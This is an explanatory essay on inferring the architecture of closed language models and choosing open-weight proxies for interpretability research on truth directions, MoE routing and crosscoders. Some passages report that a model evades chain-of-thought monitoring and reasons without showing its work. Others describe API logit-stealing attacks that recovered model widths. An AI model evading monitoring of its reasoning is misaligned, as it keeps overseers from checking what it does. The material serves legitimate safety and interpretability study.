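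In press coverage from the same week, Kahn's *Fortune* article *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) states as fact that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of the model. Kahn also writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited how far it used the looped design. This comes close to an admission, since it implies that OpenAI used the design to some extent. But it is Kahn's paraphrase, and Pachocki's published words mention only "architecture changes" in general. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) and the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) instead attribute the claim of limited use to the report in The Information. All of these accounts go back to one report and one set of replies to it, though a researcher could easily count them as four sources that agree.

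Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture, according to Kahn. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that Pachocki had co-authored a 2025 paper asking developers to report reductions in visible reasoning. On 6 September he published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* says explains why monitoring a model's reasoning is necessary and difficult. Understanding AI, writing some weeks later, treats recurrent depth in Astra as settled, but the OpenAI statement it quotes about depth is still the one from September. The Arabic news site Elbadil reports in *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) that Pachocki released internal training curves in November. Such curves would show how well a model learned to predict text, but many different architectures could have produced them.

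Test results don't settle the matter either. Understanding AI quotes OpenAI's system card, a document about a model's capabilities and risks, as saying that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. It also mentions an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing out any reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next-best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved 20% of such tasks, for example, Astra would solve about 68%. Extra passes through the same layers could explain this, but so could more distinct layers or better training. Raschka notes that more capable models have long needed fewer tokens than weaker ones from the same family.

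Looping in GPT-6 Astra is therefore best recorded as "reported, probable, unconfirmed". The report is only indirect evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a statement in OpenAI's system card that the newer model is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, but that too describes behaviour rather than architecture.

### What "within a factor of two" leaves open

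Pachocki's statement is the only thing OpenAI has said about Astra's depth in these exchanges. It implies that Astra is between half and twice as deep as GPT-4. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, and the figures that circulate in commentary, such as 120 layers, are guesses.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that GPT-4 had 100 layers. Astra's depth would then have to be between 50 and 200, and all but the last of these invented designs would qualify:

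| Invented design | Distinct layers | Layers each token passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, deeper than GPT-4 | 180 | 180 |
| 90 layers, all run twice | 90 | 180 |
| 20 layers run once and 40 run four times | 60 | 180 |
| 45 layers, all run four times | 45 | 180 |
| Ordinary transformer, shallower than GPT-4 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 layers, all run three times | 90 | 270 |

The designs that fit vary fourfold in their number of distinct layers, and two of them have no loops. The design that fails does so only because of the invented figure for GPT-4's layer count. If that figure were 140, the limit would be 280 and the design would pass.

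The forum post guesses that Astra runs its layers three or four times. It argues that a looped model probably has somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4, but at least half as many. With half of GPT-4's layers, Astra would reach the upper limit of 2D in four passes, and with as many layers as GPT-4, it would reach it in two. Three or four is a sensible guess within that range, but it assumes that Astra loops all of its layers and that its depth is near the limit.

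"Depth of the computation graph" could also mean the number of operations that have to happen one after another, rather than the number of layers. Each layer contains several of these operations. The forum post cites an estimate of about 400 for one pass through GPT-3, which had 96 layers, or roughly four per layer. If Astra's layers contain more sequential operations than GPT-4's did, the ratio between the two models' operation counts will differ from the ratio between their layer counts.

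Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in the post, raised another possibility, that the number of passes might be an adjustable setting which OpenAI currently keeps low but could raise with little or no extra training. Pachocki's statement would still be true of the model as OpenAI runs it today. If so, the target's architecture could change without any change to its weights, and perhaps without a new version name.

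Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting it into words. It accompanies a proposal that companies publish how far their architectures allow this kind of hidden reasoning. This measurement would be more precise and much more useful than a ratio to an undisclosed model, although it still wouldn't show whether the depth comes from repeating layers or from having more of them.

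### How a model's outputs reveal its width

Outsiders can't measure depth from text, but they have measured width, the number of values in the model's final internal vector. Each token's logit is the dot product of that vector, z, with the token's own learned vector. If the vocabulary has V tokens and z has d numbers, the learned vectors form a matrix W with V rows and d columns, and

logits = W · z

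A tiny model shows why this reveals d. Suppose d is 2, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). When z is (2, 5), the logits are 2, 5 and 7. When z is (−1, 4), they are −1, 4 and 3. The third logit is always the sum of the other two. Someone who saw only the outputs would eventually notice this and conclude that the three logits come from two underlying numbers.

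The same thing happens in a full-size model, such as one with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the same width as Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt yields a list of 100,000 logits, and every list is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W. Unrelated lists of that length, if there were 5,000 of them, would almost certainly point in 5,000 independent directions, but 5,000 lists from the model span at most 4,096. The number of independent directions, known as the rank, therefore stops growing at the model's width, however many lists are collected.

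This also works with log-probabilities, because subtracting the same reference token's value from every other token's cancels the softmax total. Rounding blurs the result slightly, because it leaves the surplus directions tiny instead of exactly zero. The method relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication. Google's open-weight Gemma 2 passes its logits through a curve that limits extreme values, which breaks the exact relationship unless one undoes the curve first. The rank can also be lower than the width of the residual stream, for instance if the model carries several parallel streams and merges them before the output.

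Two groups used this idea on commercial models in 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues spent less than $20 in API fees to find that OpenAI's older Ada and Babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but agreed not to publish it. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

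Both groups needed scores for far more tokens than an API normally lists. They could get them because the API let users raise the scores of chosen tokens and returned log-probabilities that reflected the change. After Carlini's group reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting such adjustments affect the log-probabilities it returns. The mathematics hasn't changed, but log-probabilities are now generally scarce, so the width of a current flagship model is usually unknown.

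The researcher also couldn't infer the closed model's parameter count from its width, or whether it is a mixture of experts. The open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral 8x7B both have a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, but Llama has about 8 billion parameters and Mixtral, a mixture of experts, has about 47 billion. Recovering W would not give her the coordinates of a truth direction either, because the outputs determine W only up to a change of coordinates.

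### Estimating size from recall, speed and price

Outsiders estimate a closed model's parameter count more often than any other architectural fact. One method tests how many obscure facts a model knows, such as the birthplaces of minor historical figures, because a larger model can store more of them. Researchers can test open models of known size, fit a line relating score to size, and use it to estimate the closed model's size from its score.

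Even a good fit gives only a rough estimate of the model's size. Suppose that a tenfold increase in parameters adds 20 points to the score, and that models of the same size typically differ by 6 points because of their training data. Six points then correspond to a factor of 10^(6/20), or about 2, in parameter count. A model estimated at one trillion parameters could easily have half a trillion or two trillion. The error grows if the closed model scores above every open one, since the line must then be extended beyond the data. The estimate would be useless if the closed model were searching the web without disclosing it.

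The speed at which a model writes gives another estimate of how many parameters it uses per token, because the hardware has to read all of those parameters from memory to produce the token. Eight chips that each read 3.35 terabytes per second can read 26.8 terabytes per second together. If such a machine writes 100 tokens per second for a user, it can read at most 268 gigabytes per token, which is 268 billion parameters at one byte each. The limit doubles if the developer stores each parameter in half a byte, and doubles again if a small helper model drafts text so that the main model completes two tokens per reading. Together, these two common engineering choices raise the limit to more than a trillion parameters. Outsiders also don't know how many chips share the work.

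Prices are less reliable still, because companies set them for commercial reasons. TecAdmin lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million input tokens until 30 November 2026 and $4 afterwards. An estimate that assumed price was proportional to size would then double, even though the model was the same. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price, so speed and price can both at least double without any change in the model. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but this is weak evidence that they are the same size.

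In December 2024, Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated from speed and price that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. He warned in the article, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, that he could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Both models are now several generations old.

These methods also measure different things, and how far their results differ depends on the model's design. Recall depends mainly on how many parameters a model stores. According to Raschka's summary, the 2025 study *Beyond Parameters* found that repeating layers left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged, while adding new parameters increased it. Speed and price depend on how much computation the model does per token, which increases when layers are repeated. Size estimates based on speed and price are therefore higher than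 those based on recall for a looped model, and lower for a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The two effects can cancel. For example, a model might store 200 billion parameters, use half of them on each pass, and make two passes per token. It would take up as much memory as an ordinary 200-billion-parameter model and do about as much work per token. Both estimates would then be 200 billion, and the researcher might take this as a sign that the target is an ordinary transformer.

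Competitors publish figures too. In April 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Anthropic's rival xAI, gave figures for the size of Claude models. He may well hear things from engineers who have changed employers, but he also gains if his own models look efficient by comparison. The researcher can record such a figure as "reported, by a rival" and should give it little weight unless the rival explains how they know it.

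### A record for three current models

The table shows the record for one flagship model from each of the three companies as of November 2026. An "unknown" can change whenever a developer updates its documentation, so she should check the current system card or model card before relying on that entry.

| Fact | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
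| Access | Disclosed: API only | Disclosed: API only | Disclosed: API only |
| Shares its weights with | Unknown | Disclosed: Mythos 5.2 | Unknown |
| Mixture of experts | Unknown | Unknown | Disclosed for Gemini 2.5, unknown for this version |
| Distinct layers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Repeated layers | Reported for GPT-6 Astra, unknown for this version | Unknown | Unknown |
| Depth of computation | Disclosed for GPT-6 Astra, only relative to GPT-4 | Unknown | Unknown |
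| Width | Unknown; measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Parameters | Unknown | Reported by a rival for earlier Claude models | Unknown |

Several entries describe an older model, and she shouldn't list them as facts about the current one. She can reasonably expect Gemini 4 to still be a mixture of experts, because a company rarely abandons a design that works, but she should record that in a separate column as her own inference. She also shouldn't mark rumours as "reported". For example, a commenter under the forum post recalls speculation in the spring that Claude Mythos was a looped transformer, but names no one who claimed to know.

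Better measurements of a closed model's text and log-probabilities wouldn't fill most of the gaps in what we know about it. The model outputs only scores calculated from the final total of its residual stream, and many different sets of layers could produce the same total. The outputs therefore can't reveal the number of distinct layers, the number of experts and the rule for choosing among them, the type of attention, the number of parallel streams, the training data, or the order of the training stages. Timing and behaviour can make some designs more plausible than others, but each of these clues has several explanations.

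These gaps affect the component claim about the truth direction most, because it depends on the number of distinct layers. If layers repeat, "the middle layers" may not refer to a single stage of the computation. The information claim is less affected because it doesn't depend on where the information is.

Even a complete record would not prove that her finding carries over. The architectures of the two LLaMA-2 models are fully public, yet nobody could have predicted from them that the models would represent truth differently. The record is more useful for choosing what to study. If she doesn't know whether the target repeats its layers, she can look for a truth direction in open models that do and others that don't. If she finds it in both, she can make the claim without knowing whether the target repeats its layers.

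## Choosing open-weight models and comparing them with one another

Once the researcher has recorded what she can about the closed model, she has to pick an open-weight model to study in its place. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online collection of diagrams and fact sheets, covers well over a hundred models with public weights. She could choose by developer, size, architecture, post-training or available tools, but these criteria seldom lead to the same model.

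### What each criterion gains and costs

A proxy from the target's own developer probably shares some of its training data, code and design habits. For an OpenAI target, the candidates are gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained them to reason with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for o3, reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous material from the training text, and extended the tokenizer that GPT-4o and o4-mini use. But those closed models are several generations old. The gpt-oss models also handle only text, and their knowledge ends in June 2024.

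Gemma is the natural choice for a Gemini target. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and one mixture of experts, 26B-A4B. Google has said that Gemini 2.5 was a mixture of experts, so 26B-A4B is the closer match in that respect, though it uses only 3.8 billion parameters per token. The only xAI model in Raschka's gallery is Grok 2.5, which is much older than a recent Grok target. The gallery has nothing from Anthropic, so this criterion doesn't help with a Claude target.

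Developers also change their designs, sometimes within months. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the plain residual stream of DeepSeek-V3 with a more elaborate one and introduced new kinds of attention, but kept the expert design almost unchanged. Less than five months after V4, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) split the layers into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder and added a separate memory of 196 billion parameters. In V4.1-Flash, most prompt tokens skip the full decoder computation, so a truth probe applied at the full stop of a statement in the prompt might have no complete activations to read in the upper half of the network.

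Moonshot AI's designs were steadier for a while. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists the models of its K2 line, from K2 in July 2025 to K2.7 Code in June 2026, with the same trillion parameters and the same type of attention. K3 followed six weeks later, nearly three times as large and with a different design. If all of these models had been closed, an outsider would have had no way to tell that the design changed with K3 and not earlier.

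*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026), a hardware study, shows how much one must invent to project a developer's design forward. It scaled gpt-oss-120b up to 5 trillion parameters, kept features such as four active experts per token, and called the result "GPT-OSS-5.3-like". This extrapolation is reasonable for simulating a data centre, but it isn't evidence about any closed model. The study's other 5-trillion-parameter design has the same width and number of experts, but uses 207 billion parameters per token, compared with 95 billion for the gpt-oss extrapolation.

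A proxy's size matters because the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2 represent truth differently, so a small proxy could mislead a researcher about a large target. But large proxies need a lot of memory. OpenAI stores most of the gpt-oss weights at 4.25 bits each, which lets the 120b model fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. At that precision, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would fill about 1.5 terabytes, or 19 of those chips, before the researcher stored any activations. She also doesn't know the target's parameter count, so she can't tell whether K3 is too big or too small.

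A researcher can match an open-weight proxy to a closed model's architecture only on the details she knows, and for current flagships she knows almost none. Similar post-training matters most for claims about how a model uses the information it has, such as claims about lying. A proxy that has never learned to reason at length before answering may not show how a reasoning model arrives at a false statement.

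Choosing a model that already has interpretability tools saves the most work. Google has published a large collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2, called Gemma Scope, and other researchers have published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. But such tools tend to exist for small, dense models that are a few years old. Researchers also concentrate on the few models that have them, so ten papers that agree may all describe the same network.

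For GPT-6.2 Astra, the criteria favour at least four different models. Developer and post-training favour gpt-oss-120b, and size favours Kimi K3. The reports that GPT-6 Astra repeats layers favour a looped model such as Inkling 2 Mini, while the available tools favour Llama-3.1-8B. The researcher should choose according to the claim she wants to make. If she only wants to claim that truth can be read from the activations, pretraining probably matters most, and she can start with whichever model is easiest to study. If she wants to claim that the target relies on the truth direction when it answers, she should give more weight to post-training.

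### How far a "similar recipe" stretches

All nine models in the table are mixtures of experts, so that label alone doesn't distinguish them. The figures come from the developers' reports and Raschka's fact sheets. In "window" layers, a token can attend only to a short stretch of the preceding text, while in "full" layers it can attend to all of it. "Shared" experts process every token. "Single stream" means that these sources mention no change to the ordinary residual stream.

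| Model | Total / active parameters | Routed experts (active per token) | Attention | Residual design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 30B / 3B | 128 (8) | Full in every layer | Single stream |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | 117B / 5.1B | 128 (4) | Window and full layers alternate | Single stream |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (Google, April 2026) | 25B / 3.8B | 128 (8), 1 shared | Five window layers per full layer | Single stream |
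| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6T / 49B | 384 (6), 1 shared | Compressed | Four parallel streams |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | 2.8T / 104B | 896 (16), 2 shared | About three linear-attention layers per full layer | Attention over eight groups of layers |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | 816B / 42B | 256 (8) | About three window layers per full layer | Single stream with learned gates |
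| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA, October 2026) | 120B / 12B | 512 (22), 1 shared | 40 Mamba-2 layers, 8 attention layers | Single stream |
| Tencent Hy4 (November 2026) | 770B / 49B | 256 (8), 1 shared | Sparse: up to 2,048 selected tokens | Four parallel streams |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines Lab, November 2026) | 26B / 3.4B | 128 (8) | Five window layers per full layer | Middle 12 layers run three times |

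Muse Spark Open and Tencent Hy4 have similar total and active parameter counts, and both send each token to 8 of 256 routed experts. But Hy4 has four residual streams where Muse Spark Open has one, and the two models choose which earlier tokens to attend to in different ways. If one of them were closed and its developer had disclosed only its size and number of experts, the other would seem an excellent proxy. Yet a researcher applying a probe written for Muse Spark Open's single stream to Hy4 would have to decide which of the four streams to read.

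Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* shows the same spread across the whole gallery. Of the 138 models it counts, 46 mix windowed and full attention layers. Another 32 replace some or all of their attention with layers that compress earlier text into a running summary, as Mamba does.

Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, on the other hand, notes that DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are still structurally similar to GPT-2, from 2019. Both observations are correct, but at different levels of detail. Most of these models still pass tokens through a long stack of layers that mix information between positions and then transform it at each position. This shared structure may be enough to support an information claim about truth, but it isn't enough for a component claim, which depends on the details in the last two columns.

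Comparing architectures leaves out the training data, which may matter more. Raschka notes in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures* (2026) that technical reports from industry labs are often less detailed than they used to be. Readers can recover missing details about the architecture from the published weights, but not those about the data. So when someone says that two models have a similar recipe, readers can usually check only whether the architectures are similar.

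### Repeating the finding on several proxies

No single open-weight model will match the target, so a researcher's main safeguard is to test the finding on several that differ in whatever is unknown about the target, for example whether it repeats layers. If the finding changes with that detail, she can extend it to the target only as a conditional claim, such as "if the target has no shared expert, then…".

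Suppose a researcher doesn't know whether her target model mixes window and full attention, or whether it has a shared expert. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) compares three models of similar size that differ in these respects. She takes the version of each that can answer questions and fits a truth direction on statements about cities. She picks the best layer using one set of statements and tests it on another set that covers new topics and includes negations. Then she steers each model with the direction and counts how often its verdict on a false statement changes to TRUE. As controls, she trains a classifier on the words alone and steers with random vectors of the same length. The results in the last three rows are invented.

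| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Full | Mostly window | Half window, half full |
| Shared expert | No | Yes | No |
| Probe accuracy on new statements | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Verdicts flipped by steering | 81% | 34% | 78% |
| Best layer | 26 of 48 | 17 of 30 | 9 of 24 |

If the word classifier stays near chance, she can keep the information claim and extend it to the target, because truth is readable in all three models. She doesn't need to know the target's attention pattern or whether it has a shared expert. The component claim doesn't hold across the three models, because the best layer is a little past the middle in two of them and well before it in the third.

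Steering works poorly in Gemma, the only one of the three models with a shared expert. That expert is always active, so it might restore the original verdict after she has pushed the activations away from it. But Gemma also differs from the other two in developer, training data and normalisation, and any of these could be the cause. Until she knows more, she can't claim that steering would work on a target model that may have a shared expert.

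She could narrow this down by steering Gemma 4 31B, a dense model (one without experts) from the same family. If steering is just as weak there, the shared expert is probably not the cause. If steering works well there, the cause could be the shared expert or any other difference between the two models.

Closely matched pairs make better comparisons than three unrelated models, and the gallery contains several:

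- **Training data:** Soofi S reuses the architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged but learned from a different, German-English mix of text.
- **Post-training:** Ember-1 is Kimi K3 with further training to shorten its reasoning.
- **Repeated layers:** GLM-5.4 has 78 distinct layers, as GLM-5.2 does, but runs 28 of them twice. Its licence had not been announced when Raschka listed it, so she should check that she can get the weights.

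A pair like this shows her what one detail does in one model family. She still needs to compare models in other families to find out whether it has the same effect in them.

### Whether open models can stand in for closed ones

Three successes are less reassuring than they sound. Suppose the proxies were independent random draws from all capable language models, and a share p of those models lacked a truth direction. The chance that n proxies would all have one is

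(1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of models lack the direction, the probability that three proxies drawn independently at random all have it is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.63. Finding the direction in all three is therefore compatible, at the 5% level, with most models lacking it. If ten out of ten proxies have it, p could still be as high as 0.26, and a researcher would need 59 out of 59 to bring that upper limit below 0.05.

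Open-weight models used as proxies aren't independent of one another. Ember-1 and Kimi K3 count as two models in the gallery but share nearly all their training, and 14 models use DeepSeek's version of sparse attention. The more serious problem is that closed models aren't random draws from the population of open models. Their developers may have more computing power and private data, and may post-train for longer. Closed models may also use components that no open model has, and researchers couldn't learn the effects of those components by studying more open models.

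The best reply is that the argument shouldn't rest on sampling. Drug developers test new compounds on rats and dogs before giving them to people, even though humans are not a random draw from the mammals. The tests are informative because the species differ in ways that could matter and researchers understand some of the biology they share. Likewise, three proxies chosen to differ in a relevant detail are more informative than ten that happen to be popular. Her case is stronger if she can also explain why training would favour a truth direction, as Ravfogel and colleagues tried to do.

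A researcher can also test how well open models predict the internals of closed ones by treating an open model as if it were closed. When a developer she hasn't studied releases new weights, she writes down what her proxies predict about the model's truth direction before examining its internals. After a dozen such predictions, she can calculate a success rate. Grok 2.5 is especially useful for this because xAI offered it as a closed product before publishing the weights. It is therefore a real example of a closed model, although an old one that its developer was willing to release.

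These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. A success rate on open models, or on retired closed ones, applies to a current flagship model only if nothing new in that model affects how it represents truth, and she has to state that as an assumption.

### Separating shared features from exclusive ones

Finding a truth direction in each of two proxies doesn't show that it is the same feature in both. A crosscoder, with its single dictionary for both models, addresses this. It takes the activations of models A and B on the same text, combines them into a single list of feature strengths, keeps only the strongest, and rebuilds both sets of activations from that list. Each feature has two vectors, d(A) for its direction in A and d(B) for its direction in B, so the models can differ in width. The relative lengths of these vectors indicate where the feature belongs:

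R = |d(A)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)|)

R is 1 for a feature that exists only in A, 0 for one that exists only in B, and 0.5 for one that contributes equally to both. In practice, training favours features that help reconstruct both models' activations, so even a feature that belongs to one model tends to acquire a vector in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) saw this when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. The 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of 0.89, so their Qwen vectors were still typically about an eighth as long as their Llama vectors.

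Their remedy, published in February 2026, is the dedicated feature crosscoder. It divides the dictionary in advance into features for A only, features for B only and shared features. Apart from an auxiliary term, training minimises

|x(A) − rebuilt from A-only and shared features|² + |x(B) − rebuilt from B-only and shared features|²

where x(A) and x(B) are the two models' activations. Errors in rebuilding B have no influence on the A-only features, so nothing pushes these to become shared.

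Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the method on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions and made about 51 of them exclusive to each of two artificial models. They then scrambled the second model's coordinates with a random transformation to imitate a difference in architecture. The dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is likely with real models. It also generally produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts it had labelled exclusive, while others matched no concept.

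The comparison of the real models, Qwen and Llama, used 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations and a dictionary of 131,072 features. Because the two tokenizers split text differently, the pieces of text had to be matched first. The Qwen-only part of the dictionary contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it led to more truthful answers. The Llama-only part contained a feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature had almost no effect on the other model.

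In a second comparison, between gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the researchers unexpectedly found a gpt-oss feature that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also found a party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model and regarded this as a replication. The replication is weak because DeepSeek built that model by further training a Qwen3-8B base model, from which it may have inherited the feature.

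To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and steered both models with the result. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. Features from the dedicated parts received the top score of 5 more often than the features most skewed toward one model in the ordinary crosscoder. But a feature can also score 5 because the map translated it badly, so the researchers treat the score as a proxy for exclusivity, not proof.

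Most features that the method labels exclusive are false positives that don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The paper recommends using the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. The results also depend on the settings and the random seed. Across five training runs, the party-alignment feature appeared every time, American exceptionalism four times, and narrower features, such as one on Taiwan's sovereignty, only two or three times. The user also chooses the size of the exclusive parts (5% in the main experiments), so that figure doesn't measure how different the models are.

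For the truth direction, the shared features matter more. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a steering vector for sycophancy in Llama that had been found with other researchers' methods, not the crosscoder. They picked the shared features closest to it in Llama and averaged those features' Qwen vectors, weighted by closeness. The resulting vector made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. The researcher could translate a truth direction from one proxy to another like this and check whether it flips the second model's verdicts. If it did, that would be better evidence of a common feature than two separately trained probes can provide.

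A failed translation would be harder to interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature "exclusive" when it has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still have the concept in another form. The second proxy might represent truth along a curve, or spread it over several directions that the crosscoder didn't learn. The method needs activations from both models, so, like Sun and Toneva's test, it works only between proxies.

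## When expert counts and attention variants differ

In the invented comparison of three proxies, steering along the truth direction worked poorly in Gemma, possibly because of its shared expert. The researcher doesn't know whether her target has a shared expert, how many experts it has, if any, or what kind of attention it uses. Some findings hardly depend on these details, but others don't make sense for a model where they differ.

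### How a router chooses experts

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer is usually one matrix W, which gives a token with vector x the scores W · x, one for each expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into gate weights g, which in many models sum to one. Its output is

y = Σ g(i) · E(i)(x), summed over the k chosen experts

where E(i)(x) is the output of expert i.

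Mixtral 8x7B activates 2 of the 8 experts in each layer for each token, or 25%. That gives 28 possible pairs per layer, and a researcher could examine them all. Muse Spark Open and Tencent Hy4 activate 8 of 256 experts, or 3.1%, which gives about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of 8. Even if every token in a trillion-token collection used a different set, they would cover less than 0.3% of the possible sets in one layer.

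Shared experts, which bypass this selection, are meant to handle the processing that all tokens need, so that the routed experts can specialise. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which adapted an attribution method to Mixtral and two other models, concluded that deep models with shared experts balance specialisation with redundancy. With such redundancy, removing one routed expert might barely change the output even if that expert normally contributes to it.

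Because the layer runs only the k highest-scoring experts, a tiny change in the scores can change its output abruptly. Suppose the layer runs two of its eight experts, and the top three scores are 3.00 for expert A, 2.01 for B and 2.00 for C. The layer runs A and B with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an edit to the activation raises C's score by 0.02, C replaces B, and 27% of the output now comes from a different network. With eight active experts, the lowest-ranked one carries at most an eighth of the weight, so a single switch matters less. But every layer has its own router, and an edit in one layer can cause switches in all the later ones.

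This is a problem for patching and steering, because both edit activations. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the information the researcher added or the different experts that then processed it. Large edits often change which experts are chosen. *RouteVerify* (2026) replaced the router's scores for one example with those for another, and the chosen experts changed in 49 of 64 cases in a gpt-oss model, 63 of 64 in a Gemma model and 61 of 64 in a third model, Nano. A modest steering vector would presumably cause fewer changes. It would cause none in the first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, where a fixed hash function assigns experts from the token's identity alone.

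### Separating the edit from the change of route

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) changed the route without editing the activations, to find out what the route contributes by itself. They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers. For each kind of token, they recorded which expert most often ranked first in each layer and called this sequence of experts a path. Then they added a fixed amount to those experts' scores while the model generated text, so that the tokens followed the path.

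One test took the colon in a line of Python code, after which the model would normally write a data type, and forced it onto the expert path of a colon in a clock time. Digits then made up 79% of the model's text, compared with 9% without the intervention and 2% on a random path. The choice of experts alone can therefore change what a model writes.

Paths for topics had a weaker effect. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as probable as a random path did, but they still had less than 1% of the probability. A path for money also raised the probability of money words without making the model write about money. Digits seem to have appeared in the text because each digit makes another more likely. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%.

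The added amount also gave the forced expert a weight of about 0.96 instead of its normal 0.42. At a weight near 0.42, the religion expert still made religious words 3.45 times as probable as in the unmodified model, but at a nominal weight of one eighth the effect disappeared. Its disappearance is mildly reassuring for steering, because an expert that only just enters the top eight usually has a weight of one eighth or less.

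Religious words became 3.2 times as probable in Qwen1.5-MoE, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed no effect. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's always-on shared experts and fine-grained routing keep concepts from concentrating in any single expert. But Qwen1.5-MoE has shared experts too, so shared experts alone can't explain the difference. The models also differ in many other ways, and the researchers present the pattern only as a correlation.

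The researcher can separate the two effects in her proxy by recording which experts run with and without steering, then forcing each set to run in both conditions. The table continues the invented Gemma example, in which ordinary steering flipped 34% of the verdicts on false statements.

| Verdicts flipped to TRUE (invented) | Experts from the unsteered run | Experts from the steered run |
|---|---|---|
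| Activations left alone | 0% | 2% |
| Truth direction added | 71% | 34% |

In this case the direction works well when the experts stay the same, but the change in routing cancels about half of its effect. The shared expert would then be an unlikely cause, because it runs in all four conditions. The test also has a weakness, because holding the experts fixed makes them process activations that the router would have sent elsewhere.

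Another remedy is to subtract the part of the steering vector v that contributes to W · v, the change in the experts' scores, so that steering leaves the routing unchanged. Athmaram and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that does this. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide and 128 experts per layer, so avoiding one router rules out at most 128 dimensions and leaves at least 1,920. But the vector stays in the residual stream, where every later router also receives it. Sixteen routers with 128 experts each have 2,048 score directions between them, enough to fill the stream. A single vector added halfway through the network therefore generally can't avoid all 24 later routers, so the correction has to be repeated layer by layer.

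### Whether experts are easier to interpret than dense layers

Routing complicates interventions, but some researchers think it makes the model's parts easier to understand. In dense models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. If only a few experts run at a time, features in different experts don't interfere with each other, so there should be less need for superposition.

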